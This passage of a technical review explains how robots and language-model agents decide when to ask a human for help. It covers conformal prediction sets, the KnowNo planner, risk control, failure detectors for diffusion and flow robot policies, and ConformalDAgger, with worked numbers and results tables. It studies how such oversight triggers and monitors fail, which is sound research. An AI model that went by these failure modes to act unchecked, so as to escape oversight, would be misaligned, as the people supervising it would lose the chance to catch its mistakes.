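The agent therefore acts only if its top option passes the threshold and the runner-up does not. With three or more options, this rule can give different decisions from a threshold on the top likelihood alone. Suppose the threshold, 1 − q, is 0.30, and a robot gives one drawer 0.35 and five others 0.13 each. It acts, although its own likelihoods imply that the choice is probably wrong. The robot with likelihoods of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07 has a much higher top likelihood, but it asks because its second option also passes the threshold.

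With two options, the rule is simpler because p₂ = 1 − p₁. If q is 0.5 or more, the top option always passes, and the runner-up fails when 1 − p₁ < 1 − q. The agent therefore acts when

p₁ > q.

If q is below 0.5, at most one option can pass, so the agent acts when p₁ is at least 1 − q and otherwise has an empty set and asks. Either way, a conformal trigger with two options is an ordinary likelihood trigger with a threshold taken from data. With q at 0.70, it gives these results in the four cases:

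| Case | Likelihoods | Options in the set | Conformal trigger | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two good grasps | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both | Ask | Act |
| B: metal or plastic bowl | 0.97 and 0.03 | Metal bowl | Act | Ask |
| C: two bins | 0.6 and 0.4 | Both | Ask | Ask |
| D: two drinks | 0.6 and 0.4 | Both | Ask | Act |

These decisions match those from the uncalibrated thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95. Changing q makes no difference for the mug because the two grasps have equal likelihoods. Either both enter the set or neither does, and the robot asks either way.

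Whether the robot asks about the bowls depends on how many of the 19 past cases contained such a mistake. A case where the person meant the plastic bowl has a score of 0.97. If there was one such case, its score is the largest, so q stays at 0.70 and the robot doesn't ask. Even a score of 0.9999 would leave q unchanged, because only the score's rank matters. If there were two, the 18th smallest score is 0.97, and the threshold for entering the set drops to 0.03. The robot then asks about the bowls, but it also asks whenever any second option has a likelihood of 3% or more. As with recalibration, the robot still can't tell which confident choices to doubt.

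### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models. Their planner, KnowNo, treats each step as a multiple-choice question with lettered options. A language model writes four options, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. It then builds the conformal set from the likelihoods of the five letters.

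Without the fifth entry, the right action could be missing from the list, and no threshold could put it in the set. If the person picks this entry, they tell the robot what to do instead. If the robot asks and the right option isn't in the set, the person stops the robot. This counts as a failure, as acting on a wrong option does, though stopping is usually much less harmful. Lin and colleagues describe a related method, conformal language modeling, that uses calibration to decide how many candidate answers to generate, rather than always generating four.

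Plans with several steps need different calibration because what a robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and uses the lowest likelihood of the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task had likelihoods of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The lowest likelihood passes a threshold exactly when all the others do, so the robot can build its sets one step at a time with the same q, without knowing what comes later. As long as every set contains the right option, the robot takes the right step each time, alone or with help, and stays in the kind of situation that the calibration covered, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

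Longer tasks have more steps at which the right option could get a low likelihood. Suppose the right option falls below 0.30 in 2% of steps, independently at each step. About 18% of ten-step tasks would include at least one such step, so a threshold of 0.30 would be too high for a 90% target. The robot would have to use a lower threshold and ask more often.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo with 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. The target success rate was 75%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least likely until their total likelihood passes a chosen threshold. They set this threshold at 0.58, which matched KnowNo's planning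 success in simulation, and then ran 50 trials of each method on the real robot.

| Method | Task success | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| Simple Set | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Never asking | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | – |

KnowNo and Simple Set succeeded about equally often, with a difference of one task out of 50. The difference in how often they asked for help is more convincing. Even so, KnowNo needed help at least once in 46 of its 50 tasks, so the robot could seldom work unattended.

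Simple Set keeps only one option when the top likelihood passes 0.58, so it is in effect a likelihood trigger. Checking the runner-up therefore seems better than checking the top option, though later work suggests another explanation, that Simple Set gives the person an incomplete list.

KnowNo also has a version for tasks with several acceptable options, such as fetching any soda. During calibration, it treats the most likely acceptable option as the right one, and the set then contains that option at the chosen rate, which preserves the guarantee. The robot can still ask unnecessary questions, because two equally likely sodas enter the set together or not at all, as the two grasps do.

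### Asking fewer questions

If the likelihoods are accurate, the standard construction gives the smallest sets on average for a given level of set coverage. But a busy person may care more about how often the robot interrupts than about whether it offers two options or four. Ren and colleagues left this problem to future work, and Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) took it up in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*.

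Wang, Sun and Dobriban proved that minimizing only interruptions leads to sets that contain either only the top option or every option. This is because once an agent has decided to ask, listing the remaining options causes no further interruption and ensures that the right one is included. The agent therefore acts if the top option's likelihood passes a threshold and otherwise shows every option, which is the same as the plain likelihood trigger with a calibrated threshold.

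Wang, Sun and Dobriban tested the likelihood threshold with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. At 95% set coverage, the standard construction produced more than one option for 67.5% of questions, while the likelihood threshold did so for 54.4%. The average set grew only from 2.43 to 2.63 options. In a test with images in 1,000 categories, the likelihood threshold nearly halved the share of sets with several options, from 46.6% to 24.9%, but the average set grew from about 2 categories to 249. Because such long lists are impractical to read, they also give a compromise that penalizes both interruptions and long lists. It produced several options for 58.7% of the exam questions and 37.0% of the images, with average sets of about 2.5 options in both tests.

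This helps explain KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set. When an agent using Simple Set asks a human, its list of options stops once their total likelihood passes 0.58, so the right option may be missing and the question wasted. An agent that used likelihood to decide when to ask, but then showed all five options, could reach the same success with fewer questions. For an agent choosing among a handful of options, the exam results support that design over the standard conformal set.

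Training the model to produce smaller conformal sets can also reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to steer a simulated robot around a grid using six actions. The training penalizes the model when the set contains both the right action and another one. If the right action is missing, the penalty does not apply, and ordinary training first pushes the model towards the right action. An earlier method without this safeguard learned nothing, because the model started out confidently wrong and the training signal vanished.

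At a 95% target, the robot needed help in 9.7% of steps and completed 49.8% of missions without any help. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 12.7% and 41.2%. The original model had asked at every step, so most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned models produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions, well above the target, so both asked for help more often than the guarantee required.

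Yuan and colleagues build conformal sets in the same way for the vision-language model that picks their robot's actions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all cases. An agent that faces 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones can reach 90% coverage if its sets include the right option in every easy case and none of the hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that coverage can be unacceptably poor for individual predictions even when the average is on target. The standard construction doesn't guarantee coverage for each kind of case separately, though calibrating within groups of similar cases can help. In one image test by Wang, Sun and Dobriban, the standard sets contained the right label 95% of the time overall, but only about 75% of the time in the worst of the groups they formed by set size.

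Averaging matters more for an agent than for a classifier because misses can concentrate in the cases where the agent acts alone. Suppose a robot asks in 60 cases out of 100, and the right option is always in the set. It acts in the other 40 and is wrong in 10 of them. Its set coverage is 90%, exactly as promised, but a quarter of its unsupervised actions are mistakes. In general, the guarantee only limits the error rate among unsupervised actions to

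ε ÷ answered share.

If ε is 0.1 and the robot acts alone in 40% of cases, the guarantee limits its error rate in those cases to 25%. If it acts alone in fewer than 10% of cases, the guarantee doesn't limit that error rate.

The guarantee also averages over possible collections of calibration cases, although a developer has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) calculates that, with 500 cases and a target miss rate of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the true miss rate exceeds the target. The excess is usually small, about a percentage point. With 19 independent cases, there is a 42% chance that the true miss rate is above 10% and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly so that 99% of possible collections meet the target. For an 85% coverage target with 400 cases, that means aiming for about 89%.

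The promise of task success needs two further assumptions, both of which Ren and colleagues acknowledge. One is that the overseer always picks the right option when it is in the set. If the overseer makes a mistake in a share e of the questions, and the robot asks in a share h of single-step tasks, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to

1 − ε − (e × h).

If ε is 0.1, the agent asks for help 60% of the time and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, the guarantee is 84% instead of 90%.

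The other assumption is that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The plans were right 87% of the time, so the conformal guarantee held for them, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Exchangeability, the proof's assumption that new cases resemble the old ones, can also fail. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that set coverage fell from 90% to 74% when language models saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer. But when Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros moved their robot to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating, it still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions, above the 95% target. The mission types were unchanged, though, so this was a fairly easy test.

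A change in the agent can also cause the shift. If developers retrain a policy on the overseer's answers, its likelihoods change and the old q no longer applies. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) limit how far a new policy may depart from a trusted old one. They cap the ratio of the likelihoods the two policies give to the same action, and use data from the old policy to find the highest cap that keeps risk within a chosen level. The method requires a trusted policy to start from.

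### Limiting harm instead of misses

Even if all these assumptions hold, set coverage gives every miss the same weight. Leaving out the plastic bowl loses 0.85 in value and leaving out the preferred drink loses 0.03, but each counts as one miss. With a 90% target, the misses allowed in 10% of cases could all result in damaged microwaves.

Conformal risk control, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, answers this objection by limiting an average loss instead of the rate of misses. The loss can be any bounded quantity that never increases as the set grows. Let B be the largest possible loss and α the highest acceptable average. The developer chooses the smallest sets for which

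(total loss on the N past cases + B) ÷ (N + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B treats the new case as if it had the largest possible loss. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α.

With 19 past cases, B at 1 and α at 0.1, the total loss on those cases can be at most 1. If every miss counts as 1, the sets may miss once, so the cutoff is again the 18th smallest score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the ordinary conformal set is this special case. If the losses are instead 0.85 for a bowl, 0.35 for a bin and 0.03 for a drink, the limit allows one missed bowl or two missed bins. It would also allow a missed drink in all 19 cases, for a total loss of 0.57.

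The method also works well in practice on problems where a prediction can miss part of the correct answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark growths in medical images, aiming to miss no more than 10% of their pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

Risk control sets a better threshold for asking, but the agent still compares only likelihoods with it. The bins and the drinks have the same likelihoods, so they still get the same decision. If past cases include many damaged microwaves, the threshold drops and the robot asks more often about everything.

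The total loss can also rise as the set grows, because adding the second drink removes a possible loss of 0.03 but adds a question, which carries a loss of 0.05. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the opposite as a basic requirement of the method: a more cautious choice must never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. To fix this, they replace each loss with the worst loss at any more cautious setting. But the most cautious setting is to ask every time, with a loss of 0.05, so the fix can never guarantee a better result than always asking. Prinster and colleagues instead search from the cautious end and stop before the average loss first exceeds the limit. This gives a guarantee under extra assumptions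 about how smoothly the loss changes and how little any one case affects the chosen setting.

A simpler approach is to set a limit on failures and ask as rarely as that limit allows. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) do this for vision-language policies that control robot arms in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They train a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks when the estimate is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run complete tasks at each candidate value, count the failures, and keep only the thresholds with so few failures that a true failure rate above the limit is very unlikely. From these, they pick the threshold at which the robot asks the fewest questions.

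Approving a threshold requires strong evidence. Suppose the limit is 10% failures, there are 10 candidate thresholds, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of approving a bad one. Each candidate then has to pass a test at the 1% level. In 50 runs, a robot that fails 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of no failures and about a 3.4% chance of at most one. So a threshold would pass only if it had no failures in 50 runs, and testing all 10 would take 500 runs.

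In return, the guarantee covers success on the whole task. It accounts for failed grasps and an expert's mistakes, provided that they are as common in use as in calibration. In simulated tests with three policies, the method raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that couldn't ask, and it met the chosen target in most settings. Access to an expert would be expected to raise success, so meeting most of the targets is better evidence for the calibration.

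Limiting average harm may still be too weak if some people bear most of it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average effect is positive, so a rule based only on averages would treat everyone. Their method limits the probability that a decision leaves someone worse off than they would have been without treatment. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so the method uses randomized experiments and stand-in labels for harm. The developer of an agent has the same problem, because a record of what happened when the agent acted doesn't show what would have happened if it had asked. Having the agent ask at random in some calibration cases would provide evidence similar to that from a randomized experiment.

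Conformal methods don't have to use likelihood alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that any family of sets will do if each is contained in the next larger one. A robot could keep its top option and add every other option for which

likelihood × value lost by leaving it out

is above a calibrated cutoff. The product is 0 for the second grasp, 0.012 for the second drink, 0.0255 for the plastic bowl and 0.14 for the second bin. With a cutoff of 0.02, the robot would ask about the bowls and the bins and act on the mug and the drinks, which is right in all four cases. The cutoff has to fall between 0.012 and 0.0255, and the robot needs to know roughly what each mistake would cost.

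## Applying triggers to robot policies with several good actions

Comparing options by likelihood and lost value requires a list of options. In KnowNo, a language model writes that list. A policy that moves a robot arm usually has no such list because it chooses among infinitely many gripper positions. The good positions often form several separate clusters.

### How the policies produce actions

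A diffusion policy starts with a random action and removes the noise in steps. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, write each step as

new action = β × (old action − γ × predicted noise + fresh noise).

A neural network uses the robot's observations to predict the noise, and β, γ and the amount of fresh noise depend on the step. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so one policy can learn to pick up a mug by either the handle or the rim.

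A flow policy also begins with noise, but its network predicts a velocity v, which the policy follows for one unit of time:

action = random start + ∫₀¹ v dt.

Vision-language-action models are vision-language policies that control robots. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes two main designs. Early models such as OpenVLA output actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, while later ones such as π0 use a flow network to produce continuous movements.

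A model that writes actions as tokens also gives their likelihood, but a flow policy produces an action without its density. To calculate the density, a developer has to trace the action back to its random start and work out how much the flow squeezed or stretched the space around it on the way:

log density of action = log density of start − ∫₀¹ (divergence of v) dt.

The divergence adds up how fast each component of the velocity changes along its own axis. A plan of 16 movements with 7 numbers each requires 112 derivatives at every point on the path. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) that the integral of the divergence along the path is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Diffusion policies have a similar problem, because many noisy paths can end in the same action and the exact density has to account for all of them. For this reason,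 Agia compares batches of sampled actions in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Even an exact density would depend on the unit of measurement.

Most of these policies plan a chunk of several actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a robot plans 16 actions and carries out 8, the second half of each plan covers the same moments as the first half of the next, and some triggers use this overlap.

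### Substitutes for likelihood

The simplest substitute is the variance across sampled actions, but it can be high even when every action is safe. Suppose a robot has to reach past a vase, and half of its sampled paths go 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, although every path is safe. When the same robot pushes a peg into a tight hole, its samples may vary by only 1 centimetre, which is enough to jam the peg. A robot using a variance trigger would ask for help with the vase before the peg. Entropy has the same weakness, as the two grasps showed.

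He and colleagues saw variance fail in this way when a simulated robot stacked cups. Variance was highest as the robot reached for the first cup, which it could always pick up alone, and low as it tried to put that cup inside the second, which it always failed to do without help.

Another option, used by EnsembleDAgger, is to train several policies on the same task and measure how much they disagree. EnsembleDAgger builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which a robot runs its own policy and an expert supplies the correct actions, which become new training examples. But policies can disagree just because one goes left of the vase and another goes right. Running several large networks also takes a lot of compute, which is partly why Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison.

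Diff-DAgger uses the denoising loss as its trigger. It adds known noise to the action the policy has just produced and checks how well the network predicts that noise. With small amounts of noise, the error can be low near either of two good grasps, so having several good actions is less likely to trigger a request for help. However, the check must be repeated with many noise samples. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) used 32 in *VLA-FAIL* and found the check too slow to run while controlling a robot.

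A fourth method, STAC, detects changes of plan. At each planning step, it samples many action chunks and measures how much their distribution differs from the previous step's over the period both plans cover. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm if the total is high. Agia, who helped develop STAC, explains that a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but should not jitter between the two. STAC suits policies with several good actions better than variance does, because a robot that chooses one path and keeps to it does not raise an alarm.

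### Comparing outcomes instead of movements

Yuan and colleagues take a different approach, which they call uncertainty-aware policy steering. Their robot compares what its actions would achieve:

1. The policy samples ten action sequences.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, imagines the result of each one. A single chunk is too short to show much, so the policy plans its next chunk from the imagined image, and the two networks alternate until the robot would have finished grasping or placing the object.
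3. A vision-language model describes each imagined result in words.
4. The system merges descriptions with the same meaning, keeps one from each group as an option and adds "none of the above".
5. Another vision-language model, the verifier, gives each option a probability, and a calibrated threshold turns these into a conformal set.
6. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot requests a correction, and a person steers the arm.

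Merging the descriptions solves the mug problem if they leave out irrelevant details. When both grasps are described as "the robot picks up the mug", there is only one option, so the robot has no reason to ask. It may still ask if one description mentions the handle and the other the rim.

The verifier first lists what the person might want, and then calculates

P(option) = Σ P(option | wish) × P(wish).

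Take the dominant-hand request again, with all ten samples using the right-hand hole. Suppose the verifier assigns a 90% chance that the person is right-handed. It gives the right-hand option a probability of 0.95 if the person is right-handed and 0.05 if they are left-handed, with the rest going to "none of the above". Averaged over both cases, the right-hand option gets 0.86 and "none of the above" gets 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10, both options enter the set and the robot asks. If the person turns out to be left-handed, the verifier should then reject all ten samples, and the robot requests a correction. A single likelihood trigger couldn't distinguish the need for clarification from the need for a correction.

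This method still doesn't measure whether a difference in outcome matters to the person. Its calibration requires the set to include every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo's requires only one. For the instruction "move the cup to a bin", both bins are acceptable, so the robot is supposed to ask. Asking helps if the person has an unstated preference but wastes time if either bin will do.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system for a target of 85% set coverage, using 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, and tested it on 40 more. They compared it with EnsembleDAgger and human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. The table gives the average share of each run's steps that needed human intervention.

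| Task | Policy steering | EnsembleDAgger | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Inserting a block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The advantage over EnsembleDAgger is large in all three tasks. The comparison with human-gated DAgger is harder to judge, especially for the block, where the difference is only 0.01. Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step, the same as a brief moment of steering, although reading and answering it may take much longer. But the figures for human-gated DAgger leave out the time the person spends watching, which policy steering saves.

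With ambiguous instructions in the cup task, the calibrated verifier also succeeded 15 percentage points more often than an uncalibrated one, a difference of only 3 trials out of 20. Training on people's corrections added another 15 points. The robot then succeeded 85% of the time overall in the cup task and slightly less than that in the other two. The test instructions came from the same lists as the calibration instructions, so these results don't show how the robot would handle new wording.

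The guarantee also assumes that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the world model shows the block sliding into the hole when it would really jam, the robot will fail even if the verifier chooses the right description. If the descriptions are misleading in 10% of tasks, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to 75%, since these errors could all occur in tasks where the set contains the right option. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success with the block and the nut to the difficulty of simulating precise contact.

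### Asking because the modes diverge

He et al. take almost the opposite view of harmless variety in actions. Their robot asks a human when its policy has several distinct ways to continue, even if it could carry out any of them.

They sample positions close to the gripper and run each through the policy's noise-prediction network. The predicted noise gives an arrow at each position, which indicates the direction of the movement the policy favours. They group the arrows into modes and calculate

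uncertainty = D + α × V.

D is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of modes, where θ is the angle between their average arrows. It is 0 if two modes point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. V is the variance within the modes, and α is a small constant. The robot hands over control when the result exceeds the 95th percentile of results on separate validation data. None of this requires training another network. In the mug case, if the handle is to the left and the rim to the right, D is 2 and the robot asks.

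He et al. have the robot ask mainly because the choice between modes may determine which task it performs. They trained a policy to open one of three drawers, with an equal number of demonstrations for each, but didn't tell it which drawer each demonstration was for. In 100 unassisted runs, it opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle one 15 times and the top one never. If a person is equally likely to want any of the three, the robot will open the right one a third of the time on average. A person can select the drawer with a little steering at the start, and the robot can do the rest. With steering, it could even open the top drawer.

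This is a good reason to ask when the person wants a particular drawer. If any drawer will do, the robot succeeds every time, so asking is a waste. The arrows are the same in both cases, as the likelihoods were for the bins and the drinks. He and colleagues acknowledge that the policy "does not have to be uncertain" in this task. Asking also makes more sense for their policy, which can't take a spoken or written instruction, than for one that could be told to open the top drawer.

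There is also evidence that diverging modes can reveal a lack of information. In a cup-stacking task, the modes diverged as the robot tried to line up the cups with a poor view of the lower one. The robot never completed this task alone, so help at that point was valuable. But in a real task that involved picking up a nut, uncertainty was also high before the grasp, where the demonstrations included different ways to line up the gripper. Some of the help at that point may have been as unnecessary as asking about the mug.

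The table shows how many steps of human control each method needed to reach 100% success in simulation. ThriftyDAgger combines an ensemble with an estimate of risk, while HULA uses the variance of estimated values.

| Task | Denoising uncertainty | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HULA | Length of whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 55.7 | 76.6 |
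| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 54.0 | 147.8 |
| Opening the chosen drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 114.8 |

These results are strong for tasks where the robot needs help, but they don't measure how often it would interrupt someone with no preference, because the drawer task always has a right answer.

The robot also can't explain why it is asking, a problem that He and colleagues leave to future work. Policy steering could help, since its descriptions show whether two modes lead to different results. A robot might use the arrows as a first check that takes little compute, and describe outcomes only when the modes diverge.

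### Detecting unfamiliar situations and inconsistent plans

A trigger can avoid the problem of several good actions by ignoring actions. Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect framework compares nine signals, none of which needs examples of failure. Five use only the robot's observations, two use only its actions, and two use both.

The new signal, logpZO, uses a flow network trained on observations from successful demonstrations. The network converts each observation into noise, which should resemble ordinary random noise if the observation is familiar. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of such noise is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a value of 200 would be a clear warning. This method avoids the divergence calculation, which takes a lot of computation. Another signal, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful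 data. If the copy is poor, the situation is probably unfamiliar.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues ranked the signals in 16 comparisons. LogpZO was in the top three in 11, random network distillation in 10 and STAC in 9. STAC took 1.45 seconds per planning step with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. It also usually raised the alarm later than the time a successful run takes to finish, which is too late to ask someone to prevent the failure, though still useful for recording it.

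Even the best signals made many mistakes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The best signal's balanced accuracy in each setting, averaged across settings, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A developer has to choose a signal before seeing the results, so they can expect somewhat lower accuracy.

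Observation signals don't react to the two good grasps, because the picture is the same whichever grasp the robot chooses. For the same reason, they don't help with the metal and plastic bowls if the kitchen is familiar. They detect unfamiliar scenes, some of which are harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives the example of a fly landing on the table. It uses a vision-language model to check each alarm and dismiss harmless ones, which reduced false alarms but also made the system miss a few failures.

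Later results are less favourable to observation signals. Seligmann and colleagues tested two signals that need little compute on vision-language policies. Feature distance measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. Chunk consistency compares the new plan with the unused part of the previous one and divides the difference by the size of the planned movement. A 1-centimetre mismatch scores 0.5 in a 2-centimetre movement and 0.05 in a 20-centimetre one. The researchers smooth this score over time because robots sometimes change plans for good reasons.

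The table gives average results on a large simulated benchmark for two policies, X-VLA and π0.5. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random detector scores the fraction of runs that fail.

| Signal | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Denoising loss | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Chunk consistency | 0.96 | 0.75 |
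| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Chunk consistency and feature distance together | 0.94 | 0.72 |

STAC was the best signal for one policy and the worst for the other, so developers can't assume that a signal that works for one robot policy will work for another. The better signal also varied between real tasks. With π0.5, chunk consistency scored 0.95 and action entropy 0.60 on a task with blocks, but on a task with a mixer, chunk consistency scored 0.85 and action entropy 0.93. Seligmann and colleagues' combination was more dependable across tasks than either of its parts, and it added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

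Consistency signals miss a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place or stops moving, because its plans don't conflict with each other. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. Combined, this model and STAC caught over 97% of failures in tests on simulated and real robots.

Labelled failures can also help. Izzo and colleagues trained a detector on vision-language policies' features from successful and failed runs. Before the robot moves, the detector decides whether to act, reason further or abstain. On two simulated benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was 84% and 94%, compared with 66% and 75% for logpZO. LogpZO had no failures to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that the features themselves are better. SAFE, another detector trained on failures, scored 76% and 90%. Izzo and colleagues' detector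 decides only once per task, so it can't respond if someone knocks the object away halfway through.

### What a false-alarm guarantee promises

Several of these detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, but the resulting guarantee is different from KnowNo's. Xu and colleagues record the signal during successful runs, take its average at each moment and add a margin. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those runs, its signal stays below the resulting band from start to finish with a probability of at least 1 − α. Agia proves a similar result for a single threshold on STAC's running total. Both results say that

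P(alarm | successful run) ≤ α.

Neither limits P(no alarm | failed run), because the calibration data contain no failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet the guarantee. If α is 0.05 and a robot succeeds in 80 out of 100 runs, the guarantee allows an average of up to 4 false alarms, but the detector could catch all 20 failures or none.

Calibration can even hide failures when there are several good actions. If the successful runs used for calibration include both paths around the vase, the band for the standard deviation of the sampled paths has to allow for 10 centimetres there. With a single threshold for the whole task, the robot would then stop asking unnecessarily at the vase, but it would also never ask about the peg, where the standard deviation is at most 1 centimetre. A band that varies over time can avoid this if the vase and the peg always come at the same points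 in the task.

Limiting missed failures requires data from failed runs. Suppose a developer has 19 failed runs and sets the threshold at the lowest of their peak scores. If a new failure is exchangeable with these, its peak score reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 19/20, or 95%. But this threshold doesn't limit false alarms, and a new kind of failure would violate the exchangeability assumption. Xu and colleagues avoid failure data because robots fail in too many ways to list and collecting examples is expensive.

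Using two detectors also weakens the guarantee on false alarms. If either can raise an alarm and each has a false-alarm limit of 5%, the combined limit is 10%. A filter such as Rolland and colleagues' can only cancel alarms, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but the system may miss more failures.

The guarantee can fail in unusual settings, where a robot most needs a reliable trigger. Xu and colleagues tested real robots with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar object, or with a towel of a new colour. When the bands were calibrated on successful runs in ordinary settings, most signals performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Calibrating separately for each setting helped, but it requires successful runs in the new setting before the trigger can be used.

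### An overseer whose behaviour changes

The expert's preferences can change, as well as the scene. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learned to wipe away a line by moving a sponge straight along it. Later, the expert starts to prefer a zigzag. An ensemble trained on the straight movements may not detect this change, because all its policies can still agree on the straight movement.

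Their method, ConformalDAgger, keeps adjusting its estimate of uncertainty as the expert gives feedback. It places an interval around the robot's predicted action, and the robot asks when the interval is too wide. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the method updates the interval's half-width q:

new q = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here γ is the step size, p is the probability of receiving feedback at that moment, and "miss" is 1 if the expert's action is outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Without feedback, q stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.1 centimetres, p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. A miss increases q by 0.18 centimetres and a hit decreases it by 0.02, so q has no net change when there are nine hits for every miss. Dividing by p compensates for the times without feedback, so the average change is the same as if the expert had supplied an action every time.

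In simulation and on a real arm, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than EnsembleDAgger after the expert's behaviour changed, and the robot learned the new behaviour faster. ConformalDAgger's coverage guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. Over a long enough run, the share of expert actions inside its intervals approaches 1 − α, even if the expert's behaviour changes. But the guarantee doesn't ensure good coverage in the first minutes after a change, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for limited periods.

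The robot also needs some feedback when it is confident. If it gets feedback only when it asks, and it never asks because its interval is narrow, it cannot detect the change. Zhao and colleagues address this by letting the expert step in uninvited, with a small probability at each moment.

Tasks with several good actions remain a problem. If the expert alternates between straight and zigzag movements because both clean the table equally well, an interval around one predicted movement has to widen until it includes the other. The wider interval makes the robot ask which movement to use, even though the expert would accept either.

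## Keeping the trigger valid when the number of options changes

The list of options can also change after a developer sets a threshold. A robot may find two drawers in one kitchen and twelve in the next, or a company may connect its assistant to a second booking tool. A language model that usually writes four plans may write nine, three of which are the same plan in different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tests collections of 20 to 3,251 tools, from which a search system picks the ones to show the agent. *STAPO* (2026) describes a simulated household agent that had 32 possible actions in one situation and 16 in another. Yuan and colleagues' robot always samples ten action sequences, but the number of options varies once it merges the outcomes.

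### A constant lead on a longer list

Suppose an agent's top option leads every other option by 2 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. The top option is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others. With K options, its likelihood is

p₁ = e² ÷ (e² + K − 1),

and each of the others has a likelihood of 1 ÷ (e² + K − 1). The table compares a likelihood trigger that asks below 0.8 with a conformal trigger that includes every option at 0.10 or more. The last column assumes that the likelihoods are accurate.

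| Options | Top option | Each other option | Likelihood trigger | Conformal trigger | Chance that the top option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.119 | Act | Ask | 12% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.088 | Ask | Act | 35% |
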